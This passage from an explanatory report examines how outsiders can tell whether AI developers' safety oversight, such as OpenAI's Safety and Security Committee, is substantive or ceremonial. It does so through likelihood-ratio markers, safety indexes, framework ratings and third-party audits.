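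The memorandum required that within a year a second director, like Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, less than two months before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. At OpenAI, he had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He left in 2021 to found an organization that studies whether AI models could threaten people.

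*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. The appointment did leave nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on both boards. But OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing someone much less likely to object. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

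Christiano resembles the committed employees who made formal rules binding in Tilcsik's government agency, but unlike them he has a vote on the committee. His expertise should make it harder for managers to reassure the committee with a weak test. But he cannot read every report, and one new member can't change much if the others disagree. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

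In November, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If these assessors can take their findings directly to the committee, the committee will depend less on what managers choose to tell it.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The text of the approval contract and the 2024 resolution would settle what the committee can do, and OpenAI could publish both without revealing anything about how its models work. OpenAI also has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, whether it voted on Astra, what part it played in withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, when it first heard about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, or what staff or budget it has. The committee has not publicly responded to the three dismissed safety researchers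 who wrote to it in October.

OpenAI would have good reasons to keep some details private, such as unfixed security flaws. It could still publish a yearly count of the releases the committee reviewed, delayed and rejected, with the length of each delay and a general reason.

The obvious place for this is the public report on progress toward its mission that the memorandum requires from the company at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found no such report by September 2026, when the first was due within weeks, and asked OpenAI to include the committee's decisions and resources in it. The memorandum does not require that much detail, so a report about medical research and charitable grants might satisfy it without mentioning the committee.

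OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive. Even if they do, using them may become harder, because halting a model could immediately lower the share price. Under the restructured company's rules, shareholders can also remove up to a third of its directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. They can't remove Kolter or Christiano from the nonprofit's board this way, but they could remove company directors who have to carry out the committee's decisions.

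## Signs that separate substantive from ceremonial governance

Outsiders have to use what they can see to infer how much OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee governs, as they do with oversight at other developers. Much of that evidence is weak, because a company with ceremonial oversight would look almost the same.

A marker is an observable fact that is more likely if a structure is substantive than if it is ceremonial. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the fact is.

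### Likelihood ratios

A marker's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the structure is substantive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the structure is ceremonial. Under Bayes' rule, someone who sees the marker should multiply their earlier odds that the structure is substantive by this ratio.

Suppose an investor starts with 1-to-1 odds that a company's oversight is substantive rather than ceremonial. The investor then looks for a board safety committee, or for a documented case in which a review caused a costly delay. The probabilities in the second and third columns are illustrative.

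| Marker | Probability if substantive | Probability if ceremonial | Likelihood ratio | Belief if present | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Documented costly delay | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 31% |

Having a committee barely changes the investor's belief that the oversight is substantive, because nearly every company has one. The delay raises that belief from 50 to about 86 percent. Lacking a committee would be much more informative than having one, since 5 percent of substantive companies lack one, compared with 10 percent of ceremonial ones.

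The result also depends on the starting belief. A skeptic who began at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would reach only 60 percent after learning of the delay.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, and people will disagree about them. The method is still useful because it makes them ask what a ceremonial company would have done, which is easy to forget when reading an impressive charter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that all twelve companies' policies had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, so the presence of these provisions is worthless as a marker for telling the twelve apart.

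A delay is strong evidence only if the company lost something by delaying and someone other than the company can confirm the delay. Zico Kolter's sworn testimony about delays at OpenAI meets the second condition better than the first, because he did not say how long they lasted.

### A committee that never blocks a launch

Ten approvals in a row are evidence that a committee is ceremonial, but they leave a substantial chance that it is substantive. Suppose a substantive committee blocks one release in ten on average, and each decision is independent of the others. The probability that it approves ten releases in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, while a committee that approves everything would do so every time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.35, and someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the committee is substantive at about 26 percent.

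A longer record is more informative, because the same strict committee would approve 30 releases in a row only about 4 percent of the time.

If engineers fix most problems before a release reaches the review committee, ten approvals in a row are almost no evidence of whether the committee's oversight is substantive. A committee that blocked one release in 50 would approve ten in a row about 82 percent of the time. An investigator could look for the committee's influence earlier in the process. For example, if engineers added a safeguard the week before a review and wrote that the committee would ask about it, the committee changed the product without voting on it.

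A committee's use of its veto does not by itself prove that governance is substantive. A company could let the committee block a minor model it had little interest in selling, then describe the decision in every safety report.

### Markers that overlap

The ratios of several markers can be multiplied together only if the markers are independent once it is known whether the structure is substantive. Suppose a newspaper, a former employee and the company itself all describe the same costly delay. Someone who counted the delay three times would multiply 6 by 6 by 6 and become more than 99 percent sure that the company's oversight is substantive. The three accounts make it more certain that the delay happened, but there was only one delay, so confidence that the oversight is substantive should not rise above 86 percent.

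Markers can also overlap when they describe different facts. For example, companies with enough staff to find problems are also more likely to delay launches. If well-paid, permanent review staff are three times as likely at a substantive company as at a ceremonial one, multiplying this by the ratio of 6 for a delay would give 18, or a belief of about 95 percent. That is too high because it ignores the overlap. Among companies that have had a costly delay, perhaps 90 percent of the substantive ones and 60 percent of the ceremonial ones have such staff. The ratio for staff is then only 1.5, which makes the combined ratio 9 and the belief 90 percent.

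Double-counting is a particular risk with formal structures, because a company that sets up a committee usually gives it a charter, a chair, a meeting schedule and a web page at the same time. Someone with a checklist could count the committee and these four features as five signs of good governance, although one decision by the company's lawyers may have produced all of them.

### When imitation is too expensive

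Signaling theory in economics explains when a visible action reveals something about the person or company that takes it. Under this theory, an oversight structure distinguishes substantive governance from ceremonial governance only if a company adopting it for show would lose more than it gained. A company with substantive governance must still benefit on balance, or nobody will adopt the structure.

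Suppose that looking safe is worth $50 million a year to an AI developer in extra sales and lighter regulation. A committee that costs $2 million a year is worthwhile for any developer, so having one doesn't show that a developer is careful. Now suppose a developer adopts a rule that its reviewers can hold any launch until they finish testing, and that it must accept their decision. This might cost a careful developer $20 million a year, because it rarely wants to launch a model that its reviewers would hold. It might cost a developer that launches whatever it has on the planned date $200 million, so only the careful developer gains from adopting the rule.

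An expensive safety measure can separate developers with substantive governance from those with ceremonial governance only if it costs one kind more than the other. If a safety laboratory costs every developer $40 million, both kinds will build one, because looking safe is worth more than that.

A written power to stop launches is also easy to imitate if executives can ignore it. For example, the Safety Advisory Group's role in the *Preparedness Framework* demands little of OpenAI's leaders until they accept a recommendation they dislike. Because obeying the reviewers is the hard part, a record of decisions is better evidence of substantive governance than a description of powers.

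Rewards and penalties can change how much a company gains by imitating substantive governance. When courts deferred to grievance procedures, the procedures became more valuable to employers who discriminated as well as to those who didn't. Investors, regulators and rating agencies have the same effect when they reward companies for having safety committees. Penalties can reduce the gain by making false promises more expensive, but California's maximum fine is small compared with the revenue from a major launch.

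### Ten markers

The Justice Department's questions about compliance programs cover several of the markers below, including resources and access to the board. The last column matters as much as the second, because the easier a marker is to fake, the closer its likelihood ratio is to 1.

| Marker | What to look for | Who could verify it | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | Launches or training runs that the company delayed, altered or cancelled after a review, and what this cost | An auditor with dated launch plans | Plan a late launch, announce an early one and call the difference a delay |
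| Authority to stop work | A reviewer outside the product team stopped something valuable and executives did not reverse it | The board, an auditor or former employees | Write a veto into the charter and keep difficult cases away from the people who hold it |
| Staff and budget | Reviewers' numbers, computing power and turnover, compared with the teams they review | An auditor with payroll and computing records | Count product engineers as safety staff |
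| Information access | Reviewers can open raw test results and logs without asking the product team | An auditor who checks access records | Send reviewers hundreds of pages the night before a decision |
| Speed of escalation | The time from the first serious warning to a decision by someone who can stop the work | A regulator with incident logs, or a tester who sends a realistic alert | Start the clock when a manager hears of the warning, or rehearse announced drills |
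| Who may amend the rules | People who don't profit from a launch must approve changes, and models already in training stay under the old rules | Anyone with dated copies of the rules | Leave the text alone and reinterpret it |
| Treatment of objectors | Later pay, promotions and departures of people who opposed a launch, compared with similar colleagues | An investigator with personnel records who also interviews people who left | Praise objections to trivial matters, or buy silence in severance agreements |
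| Pay | People who judge safety do not earn more when a model launches on time | The board's pay committee or an auditor | Add a safety target that everyone meets |
| Outside verification | Outsiders choose what to examine and can publish without the company's approval | A regulator who reads the contract | Hire a friendly reviewer or ask a narrow question |
| Published failures | The company reports serious failures that nobody else would have discovered, and what it changed | Researchers who compare the reports with later audits and leaks | Confess only to small failures |

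The first marker is the most direct, because several of the others show only whether a structure could change decisions. A review team probably needs staff and information to do that, but it may have plenty of both and still be overruled every time.

How quickly a company escalates concerns is unusually easy to test with a harmless false alarm, much as Soltes tested corporate hotlines with questions. How it treats objectors is among the hardest signs to verify, because few people oppose launches openly and the company can nearly always give another reason for firing someone who does.

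Pay has received little attention in the disputes over AI safety reviews, although ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that promotions in their companies depended on launches. A safety reviewer who holds shares that will rise after a successful launch isn't neutral, even with a generous salary. But reviewers paid for every problem they find could earn more by exaggerating minor ones.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

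The best-known public comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

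Going by the index's short definitions, about 17 of the 37 indicators cover documents, formal structures, disclosures, signatures or public statements. Of these, four concern the content of published safety frameworks and two concern the whistleblowing policy. Others cover whether a company signed the EU's code of practice or answered the institute's survey. Most of the remaining 20 cover tests, technical safeguards, benchmark scores or how the company behaved after something went wrong. No definition mentions how a company pays its reviewers or how often a safety review changed a launch.

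Outsiders can learn only so much about how a company governs risk. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims independently and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. Only five of the nine companies returned its survey.

When the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* records both a company's policy and its conduct, the two often don't match. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. Scoring only the policies would not have revealed these gaps. The two indicators added since the previous edition cover safety incidents and military use, so the index is moving toward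 measuring conduct. Reviewers of the previous edition (2025) had already noted a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

The index also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and notes that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. These findings are useful evidence about formal power, but they don't show how often OpenAI's leaders have overridden the group or whether Google DeepMind's executives have ever refused a request to stop a deployment.

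Openness can lower a company's grade. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and its answer showed that some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers rightly treated this as a weakness, but a company that did the same and kept quiet would have avoided the criticism. An index can reduce this problem by scoring a missing answer as a bad one whenever the company could safely have replied.

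### Ratings of safety frameworks

Other instruments assess only the text of safety frameworks. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for every score.

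The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework lost points for vague wording such as "we may consider". The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The ratings make it much easier to compare the companies' promises, and a regulator could use them to find unenforceable passages.

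Scores for companies' safety frameworks don't measure whether the companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues say they record the presence of commitments, not their quality, so a company could score well by defining a threshold that is far too high. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The framework still scored 16 percent, close to the median. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who could consider xAI's conduct as well as its documents, gave the company a failing grade.

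A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests. Someone who read only the final framework would not have known the thresholds had existed, so dated copies of earlier versions are valuable evidence.

A company that adopted the best passage any rival had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that better frameworks are feasible. But a company with ceremonial governance could also copy those passages to raise its score without changing any launch decision. The gap between the median and the best available text was largest in governance, where descriptions of committees and audit functions are particularly easy to copy. Copying now carries some legal risk because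 California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but the attorney general would first have to learn of the violation.

### Reviews of whether companies keep their promises

Third-party compliance reviews are meant to fill this gap by sending outsiders into the company to check whether it follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes these from adequacy reviews, which ask whether the framework would keep people safe if the company followed it. A company can pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review, which is means-ends decoupling.

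They divide the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds:

- Structural evidence shows how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organization charts and board minutes.
- Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, attending meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish.
- Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests of a model.

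A review of structural evidence alone would mostly confirm that the company has the structures it says it has. To find out whether a safety team changed a launch, a reviewer would need other kinds of evidence, such as emails about the launch date and interviews with the people who argued over it.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a "minimalist" review as a feasible first step. An accounting firm reads the structural evidence at a time the company chooses, and the company then announces that the review took place but delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found. Such a review could build experience, but it would be nearly worthless as a sign of substantive governance, because a ceremonial company could buy one cheaply and schedule it for a favorable time. In their "comprehensive" version, the reviewer uses all four kinds of evidence every year, and the company must hold back certain launches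 or training runs until it complies in key areas, which would cost a ceremonial company much more.

A reviewer with deeper access could leak a model's design or learn how to get around the company's security. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a flaw during a security review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by letting reviewers read sensitive documents only on site and recording which files they open.

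*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels to show readers how much an audit can prove. At the first level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. A clean report today therefore can't rule out that the company misled its auditor. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from more auditing, though this doesn't make the distinction between levels less useful.

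Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside reviews, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Wilson Sonsini reports that developers must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers must also publish redacted audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

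The access rules give auditors much more to examine than raters who rely on public documents have. But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the auditor checks the company against the company's own standards. A developer can therefore make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Once every large developer has an audit, having one will no longer distinguish any of them, and readers will have to look at what the auditors examined and what they found.

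### How markers lose their value

A marker works best before companies know that anyone is looking for it. In the earlier example, a costly delay was six times as likely at a substantive company as at a ceremonial one. If investors began to reward such delays, ceremonial companies would stage them. If the share of ceremonial companies with a documented delay rose from 10 to 40 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and a delay would raise the estimated probability that a company is substantive from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

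A review can be gamed without elaborate fraud. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees follow the rules more carefully when they expect a reviewer. Employees may also keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or want the launch bonus. Reviewers also have a motive to be generous, since a large developer that dislikes its report can hire someone else next year.

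Random checks make it harder for a company to stage compliance. Suppose a company made 40 launches and large internal deployments in a year and skipped the required review for eight of them. If the company picks five cases to show an auditor, it can pick five that were properly reviewed. An auditor who picks five at random has about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the skipped reviews, and one who picks ten has about a 92 percent chance. The auditor must choose from a complete list, so the company should not be able to omit a deployment by calling it an experiment. Records of computing use could help, because a large deployment is difficult to run without appearing in them.

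The requirement that every model be reviewed can be public, and companies need to know it in advance, but they don't need to know which reviews an auditor will read. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

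Access to original records helps because people didn't write them to demonstrate good governance. A safety report written for publication will describe an orderly process. Calendar entries, draft reports and messages from the week of the launch may show that the testers asked for three weeks and got six days. A company could forge such records, but it would have to make hundreds of them agree. The bigger risk is that employees who expect an audit will move sensitive discussions to phone calls. Auditors should therefore also interview current and former employees, and treat the lack of any written record of an important decision as a bad sign.

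Outcome measures are harder to stage than procedures. One could count the serious flaws that outsiders discover in the six months after a launch and compare them with those the company found beforehand. If the company found 40 and outsiders found another 10, its review caught 80 percent of the known flaws. A company could raise this figure by discouraging outside researchers, so someone would have to ensure they had similar access to every developer's models. It would also be a poor measure of the rarest and worst harms, which may not occur within six months.

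Audit results can become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. A finding that a safety committee received full test results in March would then lapse if the company reorganized the testing team in April. Expiry would stop a company from citing one good review for years and give it a reason to tell its auditor about changes it might otherwise not mention.
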